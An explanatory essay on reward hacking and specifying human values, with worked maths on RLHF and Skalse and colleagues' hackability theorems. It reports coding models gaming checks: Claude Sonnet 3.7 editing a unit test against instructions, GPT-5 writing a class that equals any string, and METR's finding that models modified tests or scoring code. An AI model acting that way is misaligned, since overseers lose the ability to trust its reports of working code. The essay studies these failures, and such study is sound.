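# Reward hacking in language models and the problem of specifying human values

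## What are reward hacking and value specification?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system raises the score it is trained to increase while doing worse at what its designers wanted. Value specification is the work of conveying what people value to an AI system in a form it can act on. The two are linked because engineers often tell a system what to do by giving it a score to increase, and the score nearly always leaves out something they want. Much of the research on both comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and shifts towards the actions that earned more. Developers now use reinforcement learning to turn models that only predict text into assistants and coding tools, so the same problem arises in language models.

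### A boat and a test file

The best-known example of reward hacking comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), in which Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described an agent they had trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people who play it try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around it, but Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

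Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues argued in *Specification gaming* (2020), a review of such cases from the AI company DeepMind, that the fault lay in the reward and not in the learning. The points for targets were a shaping reward, an extra reward for intermediate steps that makes a task easier to learn, and they changed which behaviour earned the most reward overall. Finding the loophole is a good sign, they add, if the aim is only to compare learning algorithms, but it is a problem if the aim is for the boat to finish. Better algorithms can also make the problem worse, since a strong one may find an intricate exploit that a weak one would have missed.

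A more recent case involves unit tests, the short programs developers use to check that other code gives the expected results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests of existing programming tasks to contradict the written instructions, so no honest solution could pass. One altered test, for the machine-learning library scikit-learn, required a copied object and its original to hold different classes, although both held the same one. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 had instructions to leave the tests alone and to stop if it found a flawed one, but it changed "is not" to "is" in the test and added a comment about how Python treats classes.

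This case is fairly mild because the edited line was correct and the original was not, though the model still did what the instructions had ruled out. In a less innocent example from the same experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5 faced a test that required one value to equal two different strings, so it wrote a class whose objects count as equal to any string. Zhong and colleagues built these tasks to be impossible, and they were observing finished models, not training them. But *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes similar behaviour on software and research tasks that METR had designed to be clear and hard to cheat on. Models from several developers raised their scores by modifying the tests or the scoring code.

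The boat exploited an existing scoring rule, whereas the coding model rewrote the rule. Researchers call this kind of interference reward tampering. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) treat it as a special case of reward hacking, because a reward function could in principle penalise tampering too, if the effects of the tampering show up in the situation it scores.

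### Policies, rewards and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, or state. Researchers write it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, where $a$ is the action and $s$ is the state. A language model is a policy over text. The state is the prompt plus whatever the model has written so far, and an action is the next word or fragment of a word.

A reward function $R(s,a)$ gives a number to each situation and action. Training tries to make the total large, and the usual measure of the total is the return, the sum of rewards that a policy collects on average:

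$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\,R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \dots\big]$$

Here $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The true reward is the reward function that represents what the designers or other people want. The proxy reward is the one that training optimises. In CoastRunners the proxy was the game's score, and nobody had written down the true reward.

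The theory also needs a way to describe behaviour without mentioning reward at all. Visit counts do this. They record how many times a policy can expect to take each action in each state, with the same discount on later visits:

$$F^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbf{1}(s_t=s,\ a_t=a)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the policy takes that action in that state at time $t$, and 0 otherwise. To get the return, multiply each reward by its visit count and add up the results, much as a shopper totals a bill from prices and quantities:

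$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^\pi(s,a)$$

So the return is linear in the visit counts. Suppose a simplified boat has one state and two actions, racing and circling, and chooses between them again at every step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted number of steps is $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 10$. A boat that circles with probability $p$ has a visit count of $10p$ for circling and $10(1-p)$ for racing. If the proxy reward is 3 for circling and 1 for racing, and the true reward is 0 for circling and 2 for racing, then the proxy return is $10 + 20p$ and the true return is $20 - 20p$.

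| Probability of circling | Visits to racing | Visits to circling | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 10 |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | 30 | 0 |

Both returns change linearly between the extremes, so the policy halfway between them earns the average of their returns. Every step towards a higher proxy return lowers the true return. This linearity also limits what a reward function can express. Apart from the discount, the hundredth circle earns as much as the first, so a designer who wants only a few circles cannot specify that in $R(s,a)$ unless the state records the circles so far.

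The return is linear in visit counts, but when there are several states it is generally not linear in the action probabilities. In an example from Skalse and colleagues, someone who tosses a coin once and then walks left or right to the end of a hallway behaves quite differently from someone who tosses a coin at every step, though each goes left half the time. Skalse and colleagues' theorems about when a proxy can mislead rely largely on the return being linear in visit counts.

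### How people's judgements become a reward

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question. Clark and Amodei suggested in 2016 that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the boat from circling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies that idea to language models. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) dates the use of learned rewards in language models to around 2022.

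The procedure starts from a base policy, a model that can already write passable replies. The model writes two or more replies to each of many prompts, and people mark which they prefer. Comparisons are useful because a person who can't say whether an answer deserves a 6 or a 7 can often say which of two answers is better.

Developers then fit a reward model, a network that takes a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ and returns a score $r(x,y)$. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers reply $y^+$ to reply $y^-$:

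$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two replies have equal scores, each has a one-half probability of being preferred. A lead of 1 point raises the higher-scoring reply's probability to about 73 percent, and a lead of 2 points to about 88 percent. Training adjusts the network to make people's actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all the comparisons. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding 100 to every reply's score for a given prompt would change nothing. The reward model therefore ranks replies but does not measure whether any of them is good in absolute terms.

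Finally, developers train the language model to write replies that score well, with a penalty for straying from where it began. If $\pi_0$ is the base policy, the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)\big], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

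The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the trained model's replies are typically ten times as probable as they were under the base policy, the divergence is about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10), and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty lowers the average score by 0.23. A larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to its starting point. The penalty is used because the reward model has learned only from the kinds of reply that people compared, so its scores for very different text may be unreliable.

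RLHF thus uses people's judgements as a proxy for the quality of a reply, and a reward model as a proxy for those judgements. The judgements can be wrong. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp a ball but instead hovered between the ball and the camera, which fooled the human evaluator into thinking that it had the ball. Even when the judgements are sound, the reward model can generalise badly from them.

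A recent case shows how such an error can spread through deployed models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces frequent mentions of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors to a reward signal for a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2 percent of the datasets OpenAI audited, the signal tended to score replies with those words higher than replies to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its mentions of goblins. The habit also appeared in samples without the Nerdy prompt, which OpenAI attributes to later training on text the model had written under that reward. The habit was harmless but unintended, and OpenAI found its cause only after several model releases.

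### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, developers can often do without a learned reward. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, or runs the model's code against unit tests, and returns pass or fail. Liu and colleagues point out that the result is clear and does not depend on human opinion, which is expensive and noisy. But the method works only where somebody can supply a correct answer or a test, and it usually doesn't show which step of a long solution went wrong. Learned reward models can fill both gaps, but they reintroduce the errors of a learned judge.

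An automatic check is more exact than a reward model, but it is still a proxy. Tests cover only the cases that somebody thought of. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) point out in *SpecBench* that when passing the tests is the only feedback, an agent can write code that passes them but doesn't do what the developer intended. They look for this by giving coding agents visible tests to work against, then running the finished software on tests the agents never saw.

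*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the boat and today's coding agents in one line of development for this reason. User ratings stand in for helpful conversation, and unit tests stand in for working code. When people or machines optimize hard for a measure that stands in for a goal, the measure tends to stop tracking the goal. This pattern is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, and it predates AI. Skalse and colleagues mention universities that turned away their most qualified applicants to look more selective and climb the rankings.

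### One task, or everything people value

The designers' goals so far have been simple, such as finishing a race or fixing a bug, but even simple goals are hard to express as a reward. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A better reward would also require the top face to be above the bottom face, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A patient designer might list every such condition, and the reward would then specify the task.

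Some writers have wanted a reward function to encode human values in general. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, worried about machines much more intelligent than people. He argued that very capable reinforcement learners would often work against us, because their goal is to maximise their expected rewards and people have other goals. He proposed instead a "value learner", an agent that does not start with a fixed utility function (a function that gives a number to each possible outcome). It considers many candidate functions, treats what it observes as evidence about which is right, and picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each candidate by its probability. If one candidate has probability 0.7 and rates an action at 10, while another has probability 0.3 and rates it at −20, the action is worth 7 − 6 = 1. The designers no longer have to write down the values,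 but they still have to specify what counts as evidence about them, and a mistake there could do as much damage as a mistake in a reward.

Value learning is now the general name for inferring what people value from their behaviour, choices or statements. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described a range from narrow to ambitious versions in *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay on the website Arbital. A narrow learner infers the immediate aims of the person it is helping, such as getting an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a particular bug without creating new ones. An ambitious learner would understand that person's preferences about the very long term, well enough to keep pursuing her goals if she died tomorrow. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines the ambitious version more technically, as learning an explicit utility function from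 human behaviour for an AI system to maximise. The case for learning the function is that even small errors in a hand-written one can lead to bad results, while machine learning is good at picking the right hypothesis out of a vast number.

Christiano thought the ambitious project was very hard, and he did not see how to do it even with unlimited computing power. People give inconsistent answers even to simple questions, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's, and he doubted that there is a unified fact about "what I want" in many such cases. The system would also have to extend people's preferences to things they have barely considered, like population ethics or technologies that do not exist yet.

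The narrow project looks feasible by comparison, but it may not be enough. A machine that can plan much better than its user will at some point propose things she would never have thought of, and it can't work out whether she would approve just from knowing that she wants an appointment on Tuesday. Christiano replied that narrow aims cover more than they seem to. "Remaining in effective control of the AI systems I deploy" is itself a fairly clear short-term aim, and a system that learned it well could use all its abilities to pursue it while people took their time over the deeper questions. He expected narrow value learning to make controlling even superintelligent systems much simpler, but admitted that the connection was not well understood.

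Reward hacking makes that connection matter even to a developer who trains a system on a reward for one narrow task and has no ambition to capture anyone's values. The people the system affects care about many things besides the task, and the task reward is a proxy for all of those things, just as the points for targets were a proxy for finishing the race. Skalse and colleagues inferred from this, with warnings about the limits of their results, that a reward function must encode broad human values or risk being hacked. Whether that follows depends on when it is safe to optimise a task reward that is a proxy for everything people care about.

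## Can a reward function that leaves out some human values be safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues studied when it is safe to optimise a proxy. They began with a simpler question, whether any change of policy could raise the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such change exists, training on the proxy can't lower the true return, whichever policies it passes through. They chose this strict test because nobody can predict well which policies those will be. Reinforcement learning often stops short of the best policy, and better training can change behaviour suddenly. In one case they cite, a simulated running robot learned to cartwheel and exceeded earlier scores by so much that it broke the simulator.

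### Hackable pairs and simplifications

Take a set of policies $\Pi$ and two reward functions with returns $J_1$ and $J_2$. The two rewards are hackable on $\Pi$ if it contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

A pair of reward functions is hackable if there are policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises one return and lowers the other. If no such policies exist, the pair is unhackable. Ties are allowed, so an unhackable proxy may give the same return to policies that differ in true return. The definition is symmetric, so it doesn't matter which reward is the proxy.

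Some pairs of reward functions are unhackable for uninteresting reasons. Equivalent rewards rank all policies in the same order, so a change of policy that raises one can't lower the other. A trivial reward gives every policy the same value, so no change of policy can raise it. A designer would like a proxy that leaves out some human values but still ranks some policies above others, and never ranks a policy higher when it is worse under the true reward.

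The most natural candidate is a simplification, a reward that merges some of the distinctions in the true reward without reversing any or adding new ones. Letter grades simplify marks out of 100 in this way. Formally, $R_2$ is a simplification of $R_1$ if, for all policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ in the set,

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) \le J_2(\pi'), \qquad J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi') \Rightarrow J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi'),$$

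and at least two policies with different values of $J_1$ have the same value of $J_2$. Every simplification is unhackable, but an unhackable proxy need not be a simplification.

### The cleaning robot

Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy specifies whether the robot cleans each room, so there are eight policies, and the return is the sum of the rewards for the rooms cleaned. The owner cares about all three rooms equally, so the true reward is (1, 1, 1). A designer who forgets the kitchen would use (1, 1, 0), and one who also forgets the bedroom would use (1, 0, 0).

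| Rooms cleaned | True return | Proxy (1, 1, 0) | Proxy (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Attic, bedroom | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Attic, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom, kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| All three | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The proxy (1, 1, 0) is unhackable because a higher proxy return never comes with a lower true return. Policies that score 2 on the proxy have a true return of 2 or 3, those that score 1 have a true return of 1 or 2, and those that score 0 have a true return of 0 or 1. With the proxy (1, 0, 0), cleaning only the attic scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although their true returns are 1 and 2. This is the only one of the 28 possible comparisons between policies that the proxy reverses, but one reversal is enough to make the pair of reward functions hackable.

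The proxy (1, 1, 0) is safe for these eight policies, but it isn't a simplification in the formal sense, because it distinguishes between a clean attic and a clean kitchen when the owner is indifferent between them.

A designer can also reward every room but ignore differences in their value. If the true rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen are (1, 1.5, 2), the proxy (1, 1, 1) is unhackable. It is also a simplification, because all eight combinations of rooms have different true returns, which leaves no ties for the proxy to break. But if the kitchen's true reward is 3, the proxy becomes hackable, because it gives the attic and bedroom together 2 and the kitchen 1, when their true returns are 2.5 and 3.

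Skalse and colleagues offer the rule of thumb that omissions are fine if everything omitted matters less, taken together, than any detail that remains. The rule works only if the "details" include the differences in value between rooms. Suppose cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 5, 6 and 2 under the true reward, and 5, 6 and 0 under the proxy. The kitchen matters less than either other room, but more than the difference between them. Cleaning the attic and kitchen is therefore worth more than cleaning the bedroom under the true reward (7 against 6), but less under the proxy (5 against 6). There seems to be no simple general rule, and a careful designer would have to compare every pair of sets of rooms.

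### What happens when the robot can randomise

So far the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, but learned policies, including language models, usually involve chance. Skalse and colleagues do not extend the robot example to random policies, but doing so makes the safe pair of reward functions hackable. If the robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, its return is 0.5 under both the proxy (1, 1, 0) and the true reward. If it always cleans only the kitchen, its return is 0 under the proxy and 1 under the true reward. Switching from the kitchen policy to the attic policy therefore raises the proxy return and halves the true return.

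A proxy reward only has to put outcomes in an acceptable order if policies are deterministic, but it also has to get the sizes of the differences right if policies can be random. Skalse and colleagues show this with a true reward shaped like a bell curve and a proxy shaped like a step, high around the peak and low elsewhere. Suppose the true rewards are 10 at the peak, 4 just inside the edge of the step and 0 off the step, while the proxy rewards are 1, 1 and 0. Tossing a coin between the peak and a place off the step has an expected true reward of 5, compared with 4 for staying near the edge. But its expected proxy reward is only 0.5, compared with 1, so the proxy favours the worse policy.

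The more finely the robot can control its probabilities, the smaller the proxy's error must be to avoid misranking policies. Suppose the proxy has the right reward for the attic and bedroom but gives the kitchen $1 - x$ instead of 1. If $p_K$ is the probability of cleaning the kitchen, then $J_{\text{proxy}} = J_{\text{true}} - x\,p_K$. If the robot can change each probability only in steps of size $s$, two different true returns are at least $s$ apart, while the values of $p_K$ for two policies differ by at most 1. The proxy therefore misranks some policies exactly when $|x| > s$.

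| Probabilities the robot can choose | Kitchen rewards that keep the proxy unhackable |
|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 to 2 |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 0.9 to 1.1 |
| Multiples of 0.01 | 0.99 to 1.01 |
| Any | Exactly 1 |

### Why only an exact proxy is safe over all policies

The robot with a free choice of probabilities is one case of a general result, Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues, which holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions. If a set of policies contains an open set, any two reward functions that are unhackable and non-trivial on the full set are equivalent on it. A set of policies is open if the action probabilities of any policy in it can be changed slightly in every possible direction without leaving the set. The set of all policies contains an open set, so a proxy is unhackable over all policies only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does or if one of the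 two rewards is trivial. Skalse and colleagues mention only the trivial case in their abstract.

The proof is easiest for non-stationary policies, which can depend on earlier events, including a coin toss at the start. Suppose two non-trivial rewards are unhackable over all such policies. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy with the highest $J_2$ among those with the highest $J_1$. Any policy with a higher $J_2$ would have a lower $J_1$, which would make the pair hackable, so $\pi^*$ must be best by both rewards. By the same reasoning, some policy $\pi_\perp$ is worst by both.

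These two policies give us a scale. Let $\pi_\lambda$ toss a biased coin at the start, follow $\pi^*$ throughout with probability $\lambda$, and otherwise follow $\pi_\perp$ throughout. Its return by either reward is a weighted average:

$$J_i(\pi_\lambda) = \lambda J_i(\pi^*) + (1-\lambda) J_i(\pi_\perp).$$

As $\lambda$ goes from 0 to 1, each return rises steadily from its lowest value to its highest. So under each reward, any policy $\pi$ has the same return as exactly one point on the scale. Let $\alpha$ be the point where $J_1(\pi) = J_1(\pi_\alpha)$, and $\beta$ the point where $J_2(\pi) = J_2(\pi_\beta)$.

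If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\beta$, let $\delta$ be their midpoint. The policy $\pi_\delta$ has a higher $J_1$ than $\pi$, because $\delta > \alpha$, and a lower $J_2$, because $\delta < \beta$. This makes the pair of rewards hackable, which contradicts the assumption. If $\alpha$ is larger, the same argument applies with the two rewards swapped. So $\alpha = \beta$ for every policy, and the two rewards are equivalent because both rank policies by this one number.

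The robot with the forgotten kitchen shows what goes wrong when a policy's positions on the two reward scales differ. Cleaning everything has the highest return under both rewards, and cleaning nothing has the lowest. Cleaning only the kitchen is a third of the way up the true scale (1 out of 3) but at the bottom of the proxy scale (0 out of 2). Halfway between those positions is one sixth, which a robot reaches on both scales by cleaning the whole house with probability 1/6 and otherwise doing nothing. This policy has a lower true return than cleaning only the kitchen (0.5 versus 1) but a higher proxy return (1/3 versus 0).

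The proof also shows that $J_2 = aJ_1 + b$ for some positive $a$, because both returns are straight-line functions of the same number. This is a stronger result than a shared ranking. It means that a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable over all policies is the true return in different units, like a temperature converted from Celsius to Fahrenheit.

Stationary policies depend only on the current state, so they can't act on a coin toss made at the start. Skalse and colleagues therefore use a geometric proof for them, which shows that the visit counts of an open set of policies fill a region with volume. Returns are linear in visit counts, so for any point inside that region, the points with the same return under a given reward form a flat sheet through it. If the sheets for the two rewards cross at an angle, some points between them have a higher return under one reward and a lower return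 under the other, so the pair is hackable. If the sheets coincide and both returns rise on the same side, linearity makes the rewards agree everywhere. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), which is mainly about errors in a system's model of its environment, proves the same theorem by comparing the directions in which a small change of policy raises each return fastest.

The theorem also applies when we consider only policies that sensible training might produce. One such set contains every policy whose return is within a given margin of the best, however small that margin is. Another contains the nearly deterministic policies, which in each state take some action with at least a fixed probability below 1, say 99 percent. Both sets leave a little room to vary every probability, so both contain an open set.

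A cleaning robot's true reward counts the attic, bedroom and kitchen equally, but its proxy reward leaves out the kitchen. If the robot always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 99 percent of the time, its proxy return is 1.99 and its true return is 2.99. If it switches to always cleaning the attic and bedroom and never the kitchen, its proxy return rises to 2 and its true return falls to 2.

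### Finite sets of policies

A safe but inexact proxy is possible again when the set of policies is finite, as with the robot's eight yes-or-no policies. According to Theorem 2, every reward function then has a non-trivial partner that is unhackable with it but not equivalent to it. One way to find a partner is to change the true reward gradually into its own negative, which reverses every ranking. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first point at which some ranking changes, and at that point two policies tie before they swap places. The reward function at that point no longer distinguishes between those two policies, but it has not reversed any ranking.

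As first published, the theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. In May 2026, *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* showed that this is not enough. If all the visit counts lie on a single line, making two policies tie makes all of them tie, and the method ends at a trivial reward. This happens with the simplified boat that only races or circles. A reward can favour more circling, favour less circling, or rank all policies equally, so a non-trivial proxy must rank policies either exactly as a non-trivial true reward does or in the reverse order. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that do not all lie on one line. The 2026 paper describes the omission as a minor oversight, because the condition is easy to meet and the broader conclusions stand.

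Joar Skalse, who co-authored the theorem, doubts that it is much use in practice. The safe proxy is essentially the true reward with a small disturbance, so a designer would have to know the true reward almost exactly to find the proxy. The kitchen rewards in the table above follow this pattern, and their safe range shrinks as the number of policies grows.

Theorem 3 gives the condition for a non-trivial simplification, which must also preserve every tie in the true reward. Ties limit the designer's choices. If the three rooms are worth the same to the owner, and the robot's reward must be a sum over rooms, then any simplification must also value the rooms equally, so the only options are (1, 1, 1) in different units or zero for everything. In general, the number of directions left to the designer is the number of independent directions in which the policies' visit counts differ, minus the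 number of those along which ties in the true reward force the simplification to stay constant. A non-trivial simplification exists when at least two directions remain, because a single direction allows only a change of units. A set of only two policies therefore never has a non-trivial simplification, although a corollary in the original paper implies that it can.

Even with finitely many policies, a designer can't freely choose which distinctions between them to drop. Skalse and colleagues analysed an environment with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 possible strict rankings of these policies, and any reward function that gives three of them equal value gives all four equal value.

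### From hackable rewards to human values

Skalse and colleagues draw their inference from these theorems to human values in only a few sentences. Set out in full, it has seven steps:

1. Some reward function represents people's broad values in the environment where the system acts. Call it the values reward.
2. The reward for a narrow task is neither trivial nor equivalent to the values reward.
3. The policies that the system might adopt include an open set.
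4. On any set of policies that includes an open set, two non-trivial rewards are hackable unless they are equivalent.
5. So some change of policy raises the task return and lowers the values return.
6. If such a change exists, training on the task reward risks making it.
7. So a reward function must encode broad human values, or training on it risks reward hacking.

Premise 1 is an assumption. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that some scholars reject it, and that the kind of reward function they study cannot express every ranking of policies. If such a function cannot represent human values, the theorem doesn't apply to them. A narrow reward could still be dangerous in that case, but showing this would require another argument.

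Premise 2, that the task reward and the values reward are not equivalent, is almost always true because even a small difference between them is enough, and this weakens the conclusion. Hackability depends on the environment, so the only relevant values are those the system's actions can affect. A chess program that can only choose legal moves affects little besides the result of the game. But if its designer counts a draw as half a win and the players would count it as 0.6 of a win, the two rewards are not equivalent, and they are hackable over any set of policies with volume.

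A reward that includes everything people value fails just as easily if one weight is slightly off. For example, if the true reward for cleaning three rooms is (1, 1, 1), the proxy (1, 1, 0.99) includes every room but slightly undervalues the kitchen. Always cleaning only the kitchen earns a true reward of 1 and a proxy reward of 0.99. Cleaning only the attic, with probability 0.995, earns 0.995 on both. The proxy ranks the attic policy higher even though its true reward is lower, so this pair of reward functions is hackable.

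Under the theorem, then, a reward remains hackable until its last error is gone, however many human values a developer adds to it. But adding values can reduce how much true return is lost when the proxy return rises. With the proxy (1, 1, 0.99), an increase in the proxy return never lowers the true return by as much as 0.01, whereas with (1, 1, 0) it can lower it by nearly 1. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, make the general criticism that knowing two rewards are hackable is not enough to tell whether the trained policy will be good, bad or catastrophic.

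Premise 3, about the open set, holds when training can adjust the probability of each action in each state separately. This isn't possible for a language model. With 50,000 word fragments to choose from and texts of up to 1,000 fragments, the number of possible states has about 4,700 digits, and even a trillion adjustable parameters are too few to set the probabilities in all of them independently. The policies that the network can express therefore have no volume in the space of all policies, so Theorem 1 does not strictly apply. Skalse and colleagues leave infinite sets without volume largely unresolved, giving one example that allows a non-trivial simplification and one where the same attempt fails.

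Developers can take little comfort from this gap. If, at some setting of the network's parameters, the direction that raises the task return fastest differs from the direction that raises the values return fastest, then some small adjustment raises the task return and lowers the values return. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses this step in its proof for open sets of policies, but the step needs only smooth returns, so it should also work for a network's parameters. A narrow reward is therefore unhackable only if the two directions match at every setting where both returns can still improve, which is hard to believe of a reward that ignores most of what people care about. So step 5 very probably holds even where premise 3 fails.

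### Whether training would find the bad change

The theorem does not address the step in premise 6 from the existence of a bad change to a risk that training will make it. Skalse and colleagues say that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking, and that their definition is arguably too strict.

Part of the trouble is that this definition of hackability is symmetric, so it applies regardless of which of two policies training would reach first. In the paper's example, a policy that solved climate change but left the dishes dirty would make a dishwashing reward hackable, because switching from that policy to one that cleans the dishes would raise the proxy return and lower the true return. This misranking is harmless in practice, since a robot learning to wash dishes will not find a solution to climate change, and so training will never start from that policy. Simple policies with a low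 proxy return and a high true return are more worrying. Training could reach one early on, and developers would see good results and trust the proxy, but the true return would then fall as training continued.

A proxy reward can be hackable even if a particular training process never hacks it. The robot with the forgotten kitchen is an example. Its proxy return is $p_A + p_B$ and its true return is $p_A + p_B + p_K$, where $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_K$ are the probabilities that it cleans the attic, bedroom and kitchen. Suppose training adjusts these probabilities in small steps, always in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. Training then raises $p_A$ and $p_B$ and leaves $p_K$ unchanged, so from any starting point the true return rises exactly as much as the proxy return.

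The same reward function gives a different result in an environment where the robot lacks the time to clean every room. Suppose it has two hours a day on average, the attic takes two hours to clean, and the other rooms take one hour each. Cleaning the bedroom and kitchen every day gives a proxy return of 1 and a true return of 2. Dropping the kitchen frees enough time to clean the attic every other day, which raises the proxy return to 1.5 but lowers the true return to 1.5. No policy within the time limit has a higher proxy return, so successful training leads to this one.

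Experiments also show that only some inexact rewards lead to hacking. Skalse and colleagues cite work by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, who wrote proxy rewards by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. In some published experiments, the true and proxy returns rise together at first, then the true return collapses while the proxy return keeps rising. Almost any inexact proxy is hackable, so hackability can't explain why hacking occurs in some settings and not in others. In 2022, Skalse and colleagues wrote that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice with some care. METR's later findings on coding agents make that claim harder to maintain, though they are evidence about particular models' behaviour and not consequences of the theorem.

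Skalse and colleagues suggest some looser definitions. Under one, a misranking would not count if the true returns differ by less than a chosen amount, so the proxy (1, 1, 0.99) would be acceptable for most purposes. Another would count the policies the proxy misranks, weighted by how likely training is to encounter them, but that requires assumptions about the path training takes. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan later proposed a definition under which optimising the proxy counts as reward hacking only if it leaves the system worse than a chosen base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict.

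Premise 6 therefore holds only in a weak sense. The rewards alone do not rule out a bad change, so any assurance that training will avoid it must come from elsewhere, such as limits on the policies or on how hard the system optimises. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't establish that a reward must encode broad human values, and it also applies to rewards that encode them imperfectly.

### Alternatives to optimising a reward

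Skalse and colleagues concluded that alternatives to reward optimisation may be more promising, because encoding broad values seemed very hard and perhaps intractable. They name several alternatives but don't test them. One is constrained reinforcement learning, in which a system maximises a reward subject to limits on other quantities. If the robot must clean the kitchen at least 90 percent of the time, the proxy (1, 1, 0) is still hackable over the policies that meet this constraint, but increasing the proxy return can now lower the true return by at most 0.1. However, the designer can only write this constraint if they remember the kitchen, in which case they could have included it in the reward.

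Imitation learning trains a system to copy demonstrations, which lets people convey things they would never think to list. But the system is unlikely to do much better than its demonstrator, and supporters of learned rewards favour them because they can take a system beyond human performance and into new settings. Another option is a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top few percent of policies instead of taking the best one. Skalse and colleagues liken this to a simplification that gives all those policies the same value. They also mention incentive management, which means designing a system's situation so that it has no incentive to do certain harmful things.

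In his essay on Arbital, Christiano suggests that narrow objectives could be enough for AI assistants. People working with these assistants might be able to form and carry out very sophisticated plans, in which case they could need help only with their short-term aims. Theorem 1 does not refute this. Any fixed reward for short-term helpfulness would almost certainly be hackable, but people who keep judging and correcting an assistant do not rely on a fixed reward alone.

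Skalse and colleagues conclude that reward models trained on human judgements are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". Their theorem does not establish the claim about safety, because it leaves open whether training would find the bad changes. Their practical advice, which does not depend on that claim, is to use such a model to find a policy in a safe and controlled setting, then validate the policy before deployment. This is much easier for people than writing an exact reward, because they have to judge one finished policy instead of ranking every possible one. They still have to notice when its behaviour conflicts with something they value, including things that nobody thought to put in the reward.

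## How much harm can an omission do, and how much information would a safe reward need?

Almost any inexact reward can be hacked, but this doesn't determine how much people lose when a system optimises it. One influential view is that they could lose nearly everything. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), an essay on the website Read the Sequences, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky imagined a mind that had almost all human values but lacked boredom, the wish not to do the same thing over and over. It might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. Another mind might seek the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, without caring whether it had really done so. "A single blow and all value shatters," Yudkowsky wrote, though he added that only some omissions would have this effect.

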